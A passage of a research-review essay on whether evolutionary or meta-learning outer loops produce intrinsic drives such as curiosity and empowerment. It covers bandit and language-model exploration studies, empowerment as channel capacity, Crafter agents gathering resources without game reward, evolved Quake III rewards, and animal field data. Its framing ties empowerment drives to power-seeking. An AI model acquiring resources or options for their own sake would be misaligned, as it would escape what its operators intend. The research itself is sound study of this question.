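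Lange and Sprekeler trained RL² agents across a range of σ_p and σ_l values and found the same two regimes. To measure exploration, they tested the agents on bandits in which the uncertain arm was always worse. Agents trained in conditions that favoured learning tried that arm for a while and then stopped, while agents trained in the other conditions never tried it.

The agents that tried the bad arm are a borderline case. Within one lifetime, their exploration behaves like a strategy because they stop once they have evidence that the arm is bad. But their weights are fixed, so they would explore again at the start of the next lifetime, even if the uncertain arm had been bad in every lifetime since training. Only further optimization by the outer loop could remove this initial exploration.

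Chance also affected whether networks learned to explore. Near the boundary between the regimes, Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their initialization. Some gave up exploration and others learned to explore, although learning was in theory the better strategy for all of them. Further from the boundary, all the networks adopted similar strategies. One successful training run may therefore be a poor guide to what selection generally produces.

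The same pattern appeared in a maze with three rewards. The small one stayed in a fixed place, the medium one moved somewhat between lifetimes, and the large one could be in any of 11 places. Agents trained for short lifetimes went straight to the small reward. Those trained for longer lifetimes searched for the medium one, and those trained for the longest searched for the large one. Agents did worse when tested on a lifetime of a different length from the one they had trained for.

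### Exploration learned in context

Recent work applies the same idea to language models, which can adapt to a task from the record of events in their input without changing their weights. This in-context learning can serve as the inner loop.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a version of the language model Llama 3.2 to predict the reward from each action, with no exploration bonus. They scored agents on a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is an agent given the answer in advance. When each three-armed bandit lasted 30 episodes on average, the model scored 0.70. Thompson sampling, a standard method that randomly samples a plausible reward for each arm based on results so far and picks the arm with the highest sample, scored 0.61. When each bandit lasted only one episode, the model scored 0.04. With 30 episodes but a memory of only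 32 tokens (units of input), it scored −0.05.

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears when the task does not recur or the agent cannot remember. The memory result is consistent with exploration being a learned strategy, but the one-episode score is weaker evidence than it appears, because no agent can beat chance on a new bandit that lasts for a single pull. An agent that was still trying to explore would also score about zero.

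They also found that the model explored bandits when training gave it no credit for rewards in later episodes. They suggest that its value estimates vary in a way that imitates Thompson sampling, but they have not established the mechanism. If they are right, exploration can also be a side effect of uncertain estimates, without being selected for its later benefits. But in a grid world, where good exploration takes many steps, removing credit for later episodes reduced the score from 0.67 to 0.41.

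In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a four-billion-parameter model three attempts at each task. After a failure, the model wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong and used it in the next attempt. Training rewarded early actions partly for success in later attempts, multiplying that later reward by 0.6 for each attempt in between. A higher multiplier favours exploration over immediate success. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the method raised success rates by 11 percentage points on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. In Minesweeper, it also preserved more variety in what the model tried. *MAGE* (2026) extends this kind of training to games against other agents and reports higher win rates against opponents the model had not met.

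Outer loops do not always produce thorough exploration, even when exploring would help. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) trained language models on five-armed bandits with 50 pulls. Some learned from rewards, and others learned to copy UCB, an algorithm that adds a bonus for arms it has tried less often. The trained models performed about as well as the standard algorithms on average and coped with lifetimes six times longer. But they were more likely than the untrained models to abandon the best arm early and never return to it. Some models rewarded for matching UCB's choices outperformed UCB by exploring less. An outer loop that scores average reward over a short lifetime can select against persistent exploration, even if the resulting learners occasionally fail badly.

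A language model's existing beliefs also affect how much it explores. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave the arms labels that suggested how good they were. The models explored less, which improved their results when the labels were accurate and made them much worse when the labels were misleading. A language model may therefore fail to explore because its training text has made it confident, whether or not it has a drive to seek information.

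### Why drives might survive anyway

One reply to the argument from capable learners is that all of these learners are limited, as is any agent in a world too large to model exactly. That is true, and it means a reward could usually correct some weakness, but the dark room shows that the correction need not be curiosity. Predicting which drive an outer loop will select requires knowing what the learner is bad at, and the limits of a large neural network are harder to identify than a planning depth of five.

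A drive can also take less computing time than the planning it replaces. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, counted the time spent finding a good reward function as part of the agent's computing time. Their agent learned a reward function during its lifetime and used it to guide shallow planning. In a small foraging world, this worked better than spending all the time on deeper planning when the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, the ordinary planner did better, and at a depth of 11 it behaved optimally. In a larger world where the agents had to learn their own models, the reward-learning agents did better at every setting tested, partly because rewards for exploration helped them learn the models faster. An outer loop can spread its search over many lifetimes, so a built-in reward adds even less computing time to each one.

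The bandit results of Duan and colleagues support the same point. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, a hand-written algorithm with an exploration bonus collected a reward of 457.6, compared with 438.9 for the learned strategy. A simple bonus can be easier to find than a complete strategy, and the outer loop cannot select a strategy it fails to find, even if that strategy would have been fitter.

But some useful drives are task-specific or temporary. In foraging experiments by Bratman and colleagues, some of the rewards depended on the distance to food, and in the board game Othello, the learned reward was for holding particular squares. Sorg's thesis derives a bonus proportional to the agent's remaining uncertainty, so the bonus shrinks as the agent learns. This bonus provably leads to efficient exploration by an agent that cannot fully plan its learning. Good curiosity signals can also be hard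 to compute. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward calculated from finitely many of an in-context learner's predictions equals information gain in every environment they consider.

The most serious reply is that an agent may never face the conditions that would reveal its exploration as a strategy rather than a drive. Suppose that one training lifetime in ten has no hidden food, and that in the others each search finds food half the time. After five fruitless searches, an ideal learner is 78% confident that searching is useless, and after ten it is 99% confident. But if every training lifetime contained hidden food, the learner starts out assigning zero probability to searching being useless, and no number of failures can raise it. It therefore keeps searching, just as an agent with a drive would.

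*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes the underlying problem, which is that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known. An agent trained in worlds where information was always useful has had no reason to learn to recognise when it stops being useful. Once deployed, such an agent could explore as persistently as if it had a built-in drive, even though the outer loop selected exploration only as a means to food.

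### An experiment to separate drives from strategies

The persistence test needs additions to address this problem. For example, an agent could live in a building where it can always get a little food from a dispenser. Patterns displayed in side rooms would usually reveal which of several stores holds a larger meal. In a tenth of training lifetimes, all the stores would be empty, so the agent could learn that the patterns are sometimes useless. The outer loop would train recurrent networks on total food alone.

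In the test, the stores are empty throughout a long lifetime. The side rooms keep showing new patterns that the agent can learn to predict, because a curious agent might lose interest in old ones. Every visit takes time the agent could spend at the dispenser. The experimenter records how often the agent visits the side rooms as evidence accumulates that the visits are pointless.

The networks can be compared with two other agents. One has a built-in recency bonus and should keep visiting. The other is a belief-tracking planner that knows how often the stores were empty in training, so the experimenter can calculate when it ought to stop. If the networks stop at about the same time as the planner, their exploration is a strategy. If they continue for much longer, they might have a drive or be unable to adapt. Moving the dispenser would help distinguish the two, since an agent that can still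 learn will follow it. To measure how much food the agent will give up to see a new pattern, the experimenter can then increase the food lost per visit until the agent stays away.

A second group of networks should train only in lifetimes where the patterns are useful. If these networks keep visiting the side rooms but the first group stops, they persist because they never had a chance to learn that the patterns can be useless, not because the outer loop generally builds in curiosity. Each group needs many networks with different starting weights, since the bandit experiments produced two kinds of agent under identical conditions.

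Both groups can also be tested near the end of life, without changing their world. If the agents can see how much time remains, they can learn in every training lifetime that a pattern is worthless once it is too late to reach a store. A learned strategy of seeking patterns should stop before then, but a drive for new patterns need not. Lange and Sprekeler's maze agents, which could see the remaining time, turned to a small nearby reward when they no longer had time to reach a better one. This shows that the remaining time affected which reward they chose, but not whether they would stop seeking information that had become useless.

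## Selection for empowerment and resources

The kinds of curiosity described so far concern what an agent finds out. An agent could also have a drive concerning what it is able to do, such as a liking for places with many ways out, or for tools and supplies it can use later. Such a drive is closer to power-seeking than curiosity is, so it matters whether an outer loop would build it in. Empowerment is one way to express this drive as a formula.

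### Empowerment as channel capacity

Communication engineers rate a telephone line by how much the signal at the far end can reveal about the signal that went in. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, applied the same measure to an agent's control over its world. The agent's actions are the signal that goes in, its later sensor reading is the signal that comes out, and the world in between is the line. The agent's n-step empowerment is the capacity of this line:

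E = max_{p(aⁿ)} I(Aⁿ; S_{t+n})

Here Aⁿ is the sequence of n actions that the agent takes from time t, and S_{t+n} is its sensor reading afterwards. The mutual information, I, is the average number of bits that the reading provides about which sequence the agent chose. It depends on how often the agent chooses each sequence, so the formula takes the maximum over all distributions p(aⁿ). Empowerment therefore measures what the agent could do from its current state, regardless of what it then does.

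Suppose the agent lives on a grid, can move north, south, east or west or stay put, and senses its position. If nothing happens at random, its one-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells it could be in after one step. In the open it could be in five cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent where it was, so it could be in only three cells and its empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. In a sealed cell, all five actions leave the agent where it was, and its empowerment is zero.

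The corner also shows why the formula includes a maximum. An agent that picked all five actions equally often would stay in place three times out of five, and its sensor reading would carry only 1.37 bits about its choices. It gets the full 1.58 bits by choosing actions so that the three outcomes are equally likely.

In the open, the agent can reach 13 cells in two steps and 61 in five, which gives an empowerment of 3.70 and 5.93 bits. When Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent could push, and let the sensor register the box's position too, five-step empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box. That corresponds to about 221 combinations of final positions for the agent and the box. A box that could not move lowered empowerment because it blocked some paths. A pushable box made no difference if the sensor did not register it. An agent that sought empowerment would therefore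 be drawn to objects it can move, but only if it can perceive that it has moved them.

An agent seeking prediction error would watch the screen of random pixels for ever, but watching adds nothing to an agent's empowerment, because the pattern does not depend on what the agent does. A button that replaces the pattern with a new random one would add about one bit, for whether the agent pressed it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a review of the early research, also point out that an agent with high empowerment can be content to stay where it is even if it knows little about the rest of its world, whereas a curious agent would explore.

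### A universal utility

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv argue in *Empowerment*, also from 2005, that evolution cannot have tested a separate response to every situation an animal faces. Animals make many decisions in which a single error could kill them, but death is very sparse feedback, and populations are finite and often small. They hypothesise that a "local and universal" utility function helps individuals survive. It is local because the animal can calculate it without a long history or knowledge of the whole world, and universal because the same definition works for every species.

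They expect such a function to speed up evolution by smoothing the fitness landscape, a map of possible designs on which height stands for fitness. If almost every design dies early, most of the map is flat, and selection cannot favour a slightly better design over a slightly worse one. An animal with a signal that rises as its prospects improve can correct its behaviour before it dies, so small improvements in its design are more likely to produce small gains in fitness.

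Klyubin and colleagues propose empowerment as what three seemingly unrelated quantities have in common: the concentration of sugar around a bacterium, the social status of a chimpanzee and the money in a person's bank account. They suggest that each is a special case of having options. Sugar lets the bacterium live longer and reach more places to reproduce, status gives the chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives the person more opportunities.

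The examples fit the hypothesis but barely test it. Bacteria that approach sugar starve less often, so selection for survival would produce this behavior even if having more options in general gave no advantage. A real test needs a case in which the behavior that gives an agent more options differs from the behavior that increases its fitness.

The foraging world of Singh and colleagues is a three-by-three grid with a worm at the end of a dead-end corridor. At the end of a corridor, the agent can only stay or go back, so its one-step empowerment is 1 bit. In the middle of the column that joins the corridors, it can stay or move in three directions, which gives 2 bits. An agent rewarded only for one-step empowerment over its position would therefore wait in the middle of that column and never eat. Looking further ahead does not help. With six steps the agent can get from any cell to any other,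 so empowerment is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, everywhere, and gives the agent no reason to prefer any cell.

Starvation could change this. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating death as a state in which all actions have the same effect, so that empowerment drops to zero. An agent that looked far enough ahead to foresee starvation would then eat to keep its options open. But calculating empowerment exactly requires considering every possible sequence of actions. With five actions, there are about 9.8 million sequences of ten steps and about 8 × 10⁶⁹ of a hundred. A real animal or program would need an approximation, and a liking for food is one that takes very little computation.

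*Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) proposes that empowerment might guide organisms wherever they have no more specific drive, and could later "crystallize" into specialised drives if these prove relevant to survival. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since an animal with only specialised drives would fit it too.

Salge and colleagues split the idea into claims that are easier to examine. Their behavioural hypothesis is that natural evolution has produced organisms that act as if they were maximising empowerment when they have no specific goal, though the organisms need not calculate it. Their evolutionary hypothesis is that adaptation tends to increase organisms' empowerment. They acknowledge that research up to 2013 had not settled either claim.

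### Evolving sensors and actuators

Klyubin and colleagues ran an evolutionary search in their 2005 work. Their simulated world was an infinite grid with a source at the centre, whose signal weakened with the square of the distance. The agent could stay or move one cell at a time. Its sensor had up to 20 sampling points at fixed positions around it and indicated which point received the strongest signal. The search added and removed points at random and kept the five best layouts in each generation. It was run at least ten times, for 1,000 generations each time. Fitness was the agent's four-step empowerment, minus a small penalty for each sampling point.

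The best layout depended on where the agent was. Near the source, evolution produced a solid cluster of points, from which the agent could tell roughly how far it was from the centre and in what direction. At the centre, the best layout gave 4.32 bits of empowerment, the maximum for 20 points. Far from the source, the points formed a thin arc that registered only the direction of the source, and empowerment fell as low as 2.81 bits. In the 2008 experiments, which moved the agent outwards one cell at a time, the layout switched abruptly from cluster to arc between 11 and 12 cells from the centre.

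A second search kept the sensor fixed, gave it 16 possible readings, and evolved up to ten kinds of jump. Close to the centre, four jumps gave the agent complete control over its sensor after four steps, which is 4 bits of empowerment. Twenty cells from the centre, the agent could not travel far enough to reach every reading, and evolution reduced the number of jumps to two or three. Many different sets of jumps did equally well.

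These results show that a search can adapt an agent's body to its surroundings by using empowerment as the score. They cannot show that selection for survival would produce a drive for empowerment, because the search selected directly for empowerment and the agents had no drives. Only their bodies evolved. The calculation considers every sequence of actions that a body could carry out, and the 2008 paper compares this to removing an agent's controller and studying the empty shell.

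In another of their examples, selection for empowerment and selection for survival could produce different results. An animal that lives in complete darkness has no use for eyes, and selection for empowerment would remove them, as selection for survival has done in some cave fish. But Klyubin and colleagues note that if the animal can produce a flash that its own eyes detect, selection for empowerment would keep both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash had no practical use. Selection for survival should remove both if they use energy and bring in no food.

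Salge and colleagues describe an experiment that would fill part of the gap: evolve agents for some other objective and check how their empowerment changes over the generations. Even a clear increase would not show that the agents had evolved a drive to seek empowerment. Faster legs, for example, raise an animal's empowerment by letting it reach more places, even if it has no drive to reach them.

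### Agents that designers reward for empowerment

An outer loop could select an empowerment drive only if agents with the drive did well. Experiments in which designers supply the drive provide evidence on whether they would. The 2008 paper tested the drive on a standard control problem, in which a cart has to balance a hinged pole by moving left and right. At each moment the agent pushed the cart in whichever direction led to the state with higher ten-step empowerment, measured by how many final pole angles it could bring about. A pole that leans too far will fall whatever the agent does, so empowerment is zero, whereas a pole near the vertical can still go either way. The agent balanced the pole, though it got no explicit reward for balancing.

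Exact calculation is impossible in large worlds, which until recently confined such experiments to small ones. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, replaced sequences of actions with skills. A skill is a way of behaving, labelled z, that responds to what happens along the way. They define the empowerment of a state s₀ as

E(s₀) = max_π I(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s₀),

where S₊ is a state the agent reaches later and π is the policy that carries out the skills. The agent has high empowerment where an observer could tell from the outcome which of many skills it was using. One policy learns skills that are as distinguishable as possible, and the results provide an estimate of empowerment. A second policy receives that estimate as its reward and learns to reach states from which the skills work well.

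Ji and colleagues tested the method in a version of Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft where the player collects materials, makes tools and fights off monsters. With no reward from the game, the agents gathered wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. They avoided or killed zombies and skeletons, and early in training they also walled themselves in with plants and tables when enemies were nearby. After a billion steps they unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements in each run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method based on exploration. Agents rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but did not learn the more complex crafting.

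An empowerment drive is useful in a world like this. An outer loop that scored agents by achievements would probably select it over a bonus for exploring. The result is also the clearest demonstration so far that a drive for control can lead an agent to accumulate resources without being rewarded for any particular one.

But the designers defined empowerment over the contents of the agent's inventory and left out health, hunger and thirst, because an agent rewarded for controlling those readings might, for example, learn skills for lowering its own health. Under this definition, collecting materials is almost the only way to gain empowerment. A similar choice changed the behavior of a simulated four-legged robot in an arena with a ball. When Ji and colleagues defined empowerment over all 42 measurements that describe the robot and the ball, the robot walked to the middle of the arena, where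 it had the most room to move. When they counted only the ball's position, it went to the ball. The formula was the same in both cases, but it rewarded control over different things, so an outer loop searching over empowerment rewards would partly be searching over what the agent should control.

The agents also followed an imposed schedule in each episode, first building up empowerment until a switch made them use one of their skills. Fitness usually comes from using options, because an animal must eventually eat the food and a player must use the wood. An agent that only accumulated options would score badly, so an outer loop would have to limit the drive for empowerment or combine it with other drives.

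### Populations selected for survival

Evidence that evolution selects for an empowerment drive unprompted would have to come from searches that scored agents on something other than empowerment. The oldest relevant design is by David Ackley and Michael Littman (1991). *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) describes it as a design in which each agent inherits the initial weights of two neural networks. The action network selects the agent's actions and changes as the agent learns. The evaluation network stays fixed for the agent's life, and its output guides the learning.

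In Ackley and Littman's design, an unusually wide range of drives can evolve, because the agent may come to like anything that the evaluation network can compute. A general preference for having options could evolve, which it could not in a search over a short list of events. But a network is harder to interpret than a table of rewards. If a network gives a high score to an open field full of plants, it might be responding to the food or to the room to move, and finding out which would require comparing places with equal food but unequal options. Ackley and Littman could not have measured empowerment, which was not defined until 14 years later. Their design shows how such a drive could arise, but it is not evidence that one did.

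The Cyber Rodent project selected for energy, using small wheeled robots that could see, recharge from battery packs and exchange software with one another by infrared. *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2007) used only a few robots, so each one hosted a population of virtual agents that took turns controlling it. An agent could reproduce only by mating, and its chance of leaving offspring depended on its energy level when it mated. Evolution could adjust the agents' reward functions, their learning settings, and their policy for switching between basic behaviours.

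Doya and Taniguchi (2019), in *Toward evolutionary and developmental intelligence*, summarise what evolved in simulated colonies of these robots over 40 generations. The agents evolved separate reward functions for seeing a battery pack and seeing another robot's face. In some colonies, two genetically different types persisted together. "Foragers" mated only when fully charged, while "trackers" mated often, even when their batteries were low. Further analysis found that this mixture was evolutionarily stable.

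A liking for the sight of batteries is the closest any of these experiments came to selecting a drive for resources. It is narrow, because it depends on the appearance of one resource and would be useless to a robot that had to recharge some other way. The search could not have produced a broader drive, because the reward functions' only inputs were the sight of batteries and of other robots. The trackers are also evidence against the idea that selection always favours building up reserves. A full battery gives a robot more options, but the trackers did well in the same world by using their charge early.

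The simulated prey of Kanagawa and Doya evolved a more general reward, for movement. It rewards moving rather than being able to move, so an agent with it would gain nothing from standing at a crossroads, where it could go several ways.

Competition between agents might also favour general drives. Abrantes and colleagues point out that when agents evolve together, each agent's fitness depends on how the others behave. The optimal reward function then changes with the population, and evolution may have no fixed point to reach. A drive to seek one kind of food could lose its value once every rival seeks the same food, while a drive to keep options open might stay useful. This would be an advantage of the universal utility that Klyubin and colleagues describe, if evolution could find it.

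Abrantes and colleagues avoid the problem by working in simulation, where the programmer knows who is related to whom and can reward each agent directly for the survival and reproduction of the genes it carries. In two simple worlds, agents with this reward became better at surviving and reproducing than agents from a leading evolutionary algorithm. An engineer who can supply this reward has less need for a substitute such as empowerment.

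### Rewards that evolved for winning

The largest experiment of this kind selected agents for winning a video game. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents at once on a version of Quake III Arena in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018; published in *Science* in 2019). In this version, two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. A player can "tag" an opponent, who then drops any flag and returns to base after a delay. Each five-minute game used one of a very large set of computer-generated maps.

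Agents find out whether they have won only once, after 4,500 actions, and those that received only that reward learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own internal reward, with a weight for each of 13 events, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent or seeing the other side score. The inner loop trained each agent on its internal reward. The outer loop compared agents by their chances of winning, and weaker agents copied the policy, reward weights and learning settings of stronger ones. Each copied weight then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%.

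These rules restricted what could evolve. The designers chose the sign of each weight, positive for the team's own successes and negative for setbacks, and its starting size was random. Multiplying by 1.2 or 0.8 never changes a sign, so no agent could evolve a positive reward for being tagged or a negative one for capturing a flag. The search also could not add new events and could only change how much each of the 13 counted, though four increases in a row were enough to double a weight.

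Jaderberg and colleagues report how three of the weights changed over about 450,000 games. Early on, agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. This reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other side capture a flag both doubled. Towards the end of training, agents also spent more time defending their base, which is consistent with the larger penalty.

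In a variant of the game without opponents, which none of these agents had trained on, pairs of agents rewarded with the game's standard points scored 14 flags per match, while otherwise identical agents with evolved reward weights scored 23. A further change to the network's design raised the score to 37. In the full game, the complete agents won more often than strong human players.

The search still evolved only priorities among flags and tags, which have no meaning outside the game. Opponents improved throughout training, which might have favored a general drive, but the search could only change the weights on particular events, and no event represented having several routes open or controlling much of the map. Being tagged takes a player out of action for a time, so the penalty for it is the closest to self-preservation, but the designers supplied that penalty. Selection acted on policies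 as well as rewards, so a useful habit of keeping options open could have spread when losing agents copied the policies of winning ones, without becoming rewarding in itself.

The agents' networks did have one side task related to control, which was learning to change the pixels they saw. This task improves a network's internal picture of the game without adding to the agent's reward. Evolution could also raise or lower how much this task counted, but Jaderberg and colleagues plot the evolution of three other settings of the learning process and not this one. If selection for winning steadily raised the task's importance, that would hint that learning about control helps agents win, though such learning would still not be a drive for control.

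None of the searches described so far found empowerment unprompted. The "controllability" term in the work of Sygkounas and colleagues comes closest, but it measures a narrower kind of influence, and there is no evidence that selection favoured it. These results are weak evidence about whether selection would favour empowerment if it were available, because almost none of the searches could have produced an empowerment drive, and those that could, such as Ackley and Littman's, did not measure it.

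A fairer search would let the reward combine food, the recency bonus, several narrow events and empowerment over a few steps, but score agents only on food or survival. The result would probably depend on the worlds used. In the corridors of Singh and colleagues, the food is always where one-step empowerment is lowest, so the search might well give empowerment a negative weight. The weight should be positive where predators can corner the agent or where tools open up new kinds of food. To favour a general drive for empowerment, the search would need many worlds of this second kind, with the useful tools and escape routes changing between lifetimes so that narrower rewards could not replace empowerment.

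### Do human drives approximate empowerment?

Humans may be the best example in support of the hypothesis. A child will not reproduce for decades, so it cannot use its number of descendants to guide its behavior. Health, knowledge, wealth and allies are useful for nearly any long-term aim, so selection could have favored drives to pursue them as a stand-in for reproductive success. On this view, many human drives are rough approximations to empowerment. Curiosity helps people predict the world and therefore control it, status gives them influence over what others do, and much of what they find fun involves exercising control over something. Sexual attraction and love for one's family fit less well and have to be explained largely as additions to empowerment.

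The claim that these drives "derive from" empowerment could mean that people want options and pursue status and fun to get them. Status-seeking would then be a strategy that people would drop once they learned that it brought no further options. The claim could also mean that natural selection built in separate desires for status and fun because, among our ancestors, these tended to lead to more options and then to more children. The desires would then be drives in their own right, and empowerment would explain why they evolved without being something that people want.

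The first meaning has the same timing problem as Hull's theory of exploration, because children and young animals play and explore long before they have any reason to believe that doing so will increase their control over anything. People also say that they want to enjoy themselves and avoid suffering for their own sake, and it is hard to see what could show that they are wrong.

Money is a better example for the first meaning. It is too recent for evolution to have built in a desire for it, yet people learn to want it quickly and in every kind of economy. This could reflect a general ability to recognise what gives them options. It could equally be an ordinary strategy for satisfying older drives, since money buys food, comfort and standing.

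People also give up options deliberately. They spend their savings on a holiday, make promises that restrict their later choices, and have children who will limit what they can do for years. A person who cared only about empowerment would save for ever and never make a commitment. One reply is that empowerment describes only the long-term part of what people want, and that short-term pleasures compete with it. The approximation then still holds for long-term wants, but only by accepting that people have ends for which they intend to give up options, and a promise or a child is hardly a short-term pleasure.

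The second meaning is therefore more believable, and it makes human evolution weaker evidence for a general drive than it first appears. Natural selection would have produced several narrower drives that each tended to increase people's options in the places where they evolved. Such drives could still make an agent acquisitive. But in a new environment they would no longer reliably increase the agent's options, and neither would the robots' liking for batteries. Someone who gives up freedom of action for a title that brings no influence wants status, and maximizing empowerment would lead to the opposite choice.

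## Curiosity and status-seeking in animals and people

Natural selection is an outer loop whose results anyone can observe. Nobody chose the drives it could produce or the environments its animals lived in, so it avoids the main weakness of the artificial searches. But researchers have to infer an animal's drives from its behavior, because they cannot read its reward function as they can a program's.

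### Exploring without a reward

In 1950, Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys worked for hours on complicated mechanical puzzles without getting anything for solving them. He argued that they must have a drive to manipulate things. Singh and colleagues describe related findings. Rats crossed electrified grids to explore, and under some conditions hungry rats explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating. Animals also learned other behaviour when the only reward was a chance to explore.

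The rats are stronger evidence than the monkeys, because the rats endured pain to explore in one case and gave up a meal in the other. A caged monkey may have little to do besides work on a puzzle, so it may seem more curious than it would in a forest.

Like the psychologists who rejected Hull's theory, Daniel Berlyne doubted that animals learn to explore because it leads to food, partly because exploration starts so soon after birth. This suggests a drive to explore, and the economic models of evolved utility would also predict a drive for behaviour whose benefits come too late for a young animal to learn its value.

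A stricter test is whether an animal will give up food for information that cannot improve any of its choices. In 2010, Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall gave pigeons two options. The first led to food on 20% of trials, and a signal immediately showed whether food was coming. The second led to food on 50% of trials, but its signals did not show whether food was coming. The pigeons strongly preferred the first option, even though it gave them less than half as much food and the signal came too late to affect their choice.

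This behaviour could reflect a drive for information, but the pigeons may instead have been choosing the option that occasionally showed a signal for food. A signal that always comes before food becomes attractive by association. An animal that wanted information for its own sake would value a signal that no food was coming just as much as an equally informative signal that food was coming.

An animal that clearly prefers new experiences may not be seeking information. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which mice sought out highly variable sights and sounds. Their preference persisted, and even grew, after they had become familiar with how the stimuli worked. Mice seeking information gain or learning progress should have lost interest by then, unless they still had something to learn, so these mice may have been seeking variety.

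### Twenty drives and nine fruit flies

Kutscher and colleagues compared formal models of exploration with the behaviour of nine fruit flies. Each fly walked on a floating ball in the dark for about half an hour with its head held still. Activity in one part of a fly's brain weakly predicted whether it would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later.

The researchers trained 20 agents in a simulated fly's body, each with a different intrinsic reward and no other. Seven of the agents were rewarded for kinds of curiosity, three for varied experience and ten for control, including four versions of empowerment. Every tenth of a second, each agent chose one of seven actions, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming. After 50 million decisions, the researchers stopped the training and put each agent on a simulated ball, without sight or smell, for nine half-hour sessions.

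The best match was DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), a method for learning distinct skills. At the start of each training episode, the agent receives a label z, one of 50. A second network looks at the agent's state s and estimates the probability q(z|s) that the agent has that label. The agent's reward is

log q(z|s) + log 50.

This is zero when the second network identifies the label no better than chance, and reaches its maximum, about 3.9, when the network gives the correct label a probability of 1. The agent therefore learns a recognisably different behaviour for each label.

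The table shows the results for the flies and some of the agents. The last two columns give the accuracy of predicting the direction of a turn in advance, where guessing would score 50%.

| | Left turns | Right turns | Predicted from internal activity | Predicted from movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flies | 1,362 | 2,424 | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| Distinct skills (DIAYN) | 894 | 785 | 82.1% | 74.7% |
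| Novelty (NGU) | 76 | 121 | 65.4% | 66.3% |
| Learning progress | 10,320 | 295 | 60.3% | 72.4% |
| Empowerment, standard definition | 63 | 4,850 | 50.0% | 50.8% |
| Empowerment, under the agent's own policy | 10,212 | 4 | 50.0% | 34.1% |
| Increase in empowerment | 0 | 134,808 | – | – |
| Process empowerment | 0 | 0 | – | – |

DIAYN turned in both directions, and its internal activity was more predictive than its movement by about the same ratio as in the flies. None of the empowerment agents came close to matching the flies. But this is weak evidence against empowerment in flies, because the test conditions were very different from those in which the agents had trained. An agent trained to follow a smell, with no intrinsic reward, turned right 10,541 times and never turned left. The empowerment rewards were also calculated only one action ahead, or a tenth of a second, which is too short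 for most differences in an animal's options to show.

The match with DIAYN has problems too. The simulated body's posture and motion alone predicted the agent's turns with 79.1% accuracy, so its internal activity added only three percentage points. DIAYN also reproduced the wide differences between individual flies, some of which turned mostly one way, but the biologists who recorded the flies attributed part of that bias to slight asymmetries in how they mounted each fly on the ball. Kutscher and colleagues also trained each agent only once, so chance may have affected the ranking.

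They suggest that each fly may follow one fairly fixed exploratory strategy, while the population covers many. If so, evolution could produce wide exploration without making any individual fly seek novelty. But selection does not usually favour a trait just because it helps the population, so this explanation requires that parents benefit too, for example by having offspring that search in different places.

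### When more exploration does not pay

The best field evidence on whether selection favours more exploration comes from great tits, songbirds that readily breed in nest boxes. Researchers catch a wild bird, release it into an unfamiliar room with artificial trees, and count its flights and hops in the first two minutes. They then return it to the wild, where they can record how long it lives and how many of its young survive to breed.

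*Heterogeneous selection on exploration behavior within and among West European populations* (Mouchet, Cole and colleagues, 2021) combined data on more than 3,500 birds from five populations in Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany and Britain, each followed for 4 to 18 years. Exploration scores were heritable in all four populations for which heritability was estimated, with genetic differences accounting for 10% to 30% of the variation. Selection could therefore have changed the trait.

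On average, though, fast and slow explorers were equally fit. Birds with intermediate scores had more young that joined the local breeding population, but birds at the two extremes may have survived slightly better, and the two effects cancelled out. Selection favoured fast explorers in some places and years and slow explorers in others. Differences between the five populations accounted for 47% of this variation in selection, and yearly changes shared by all the populations accounted for another 19%. The rest came from differences between nearby woods and from local changes over time.

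Whether fast exploration helps or harms a bird depends on the competition it faces. Fast explorers tend to be more aggressive and to stick to routines. In one Dutch population, fast-exploring females and slow-exploring males tended to survive better in two winters with few beech nuts. In a winter with plenty of nuts, the pattern reversed for both sexes, possibly because aggression helps females compete for scarce food and helps males defend territories when more birds have survived to compete for them.

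Crowding may also matter. The Max Planck Society's *Competition favours shy tits* describes a study in which, as density rose, fast explorers survived less well and slow explorers survived better. But when Mouchet and colleagues added breeding density to their larger analysis, it did not explain the differences in selection. Cole and Quinn's *Shy birds play it safe* describes a trade-off that biologists have often expected, in which bold birds take more risks and die younger. Mouchet and colleagues did not find this trade-off. In their analysis, fast explorers had neither lower annual survival nor more fledglings.

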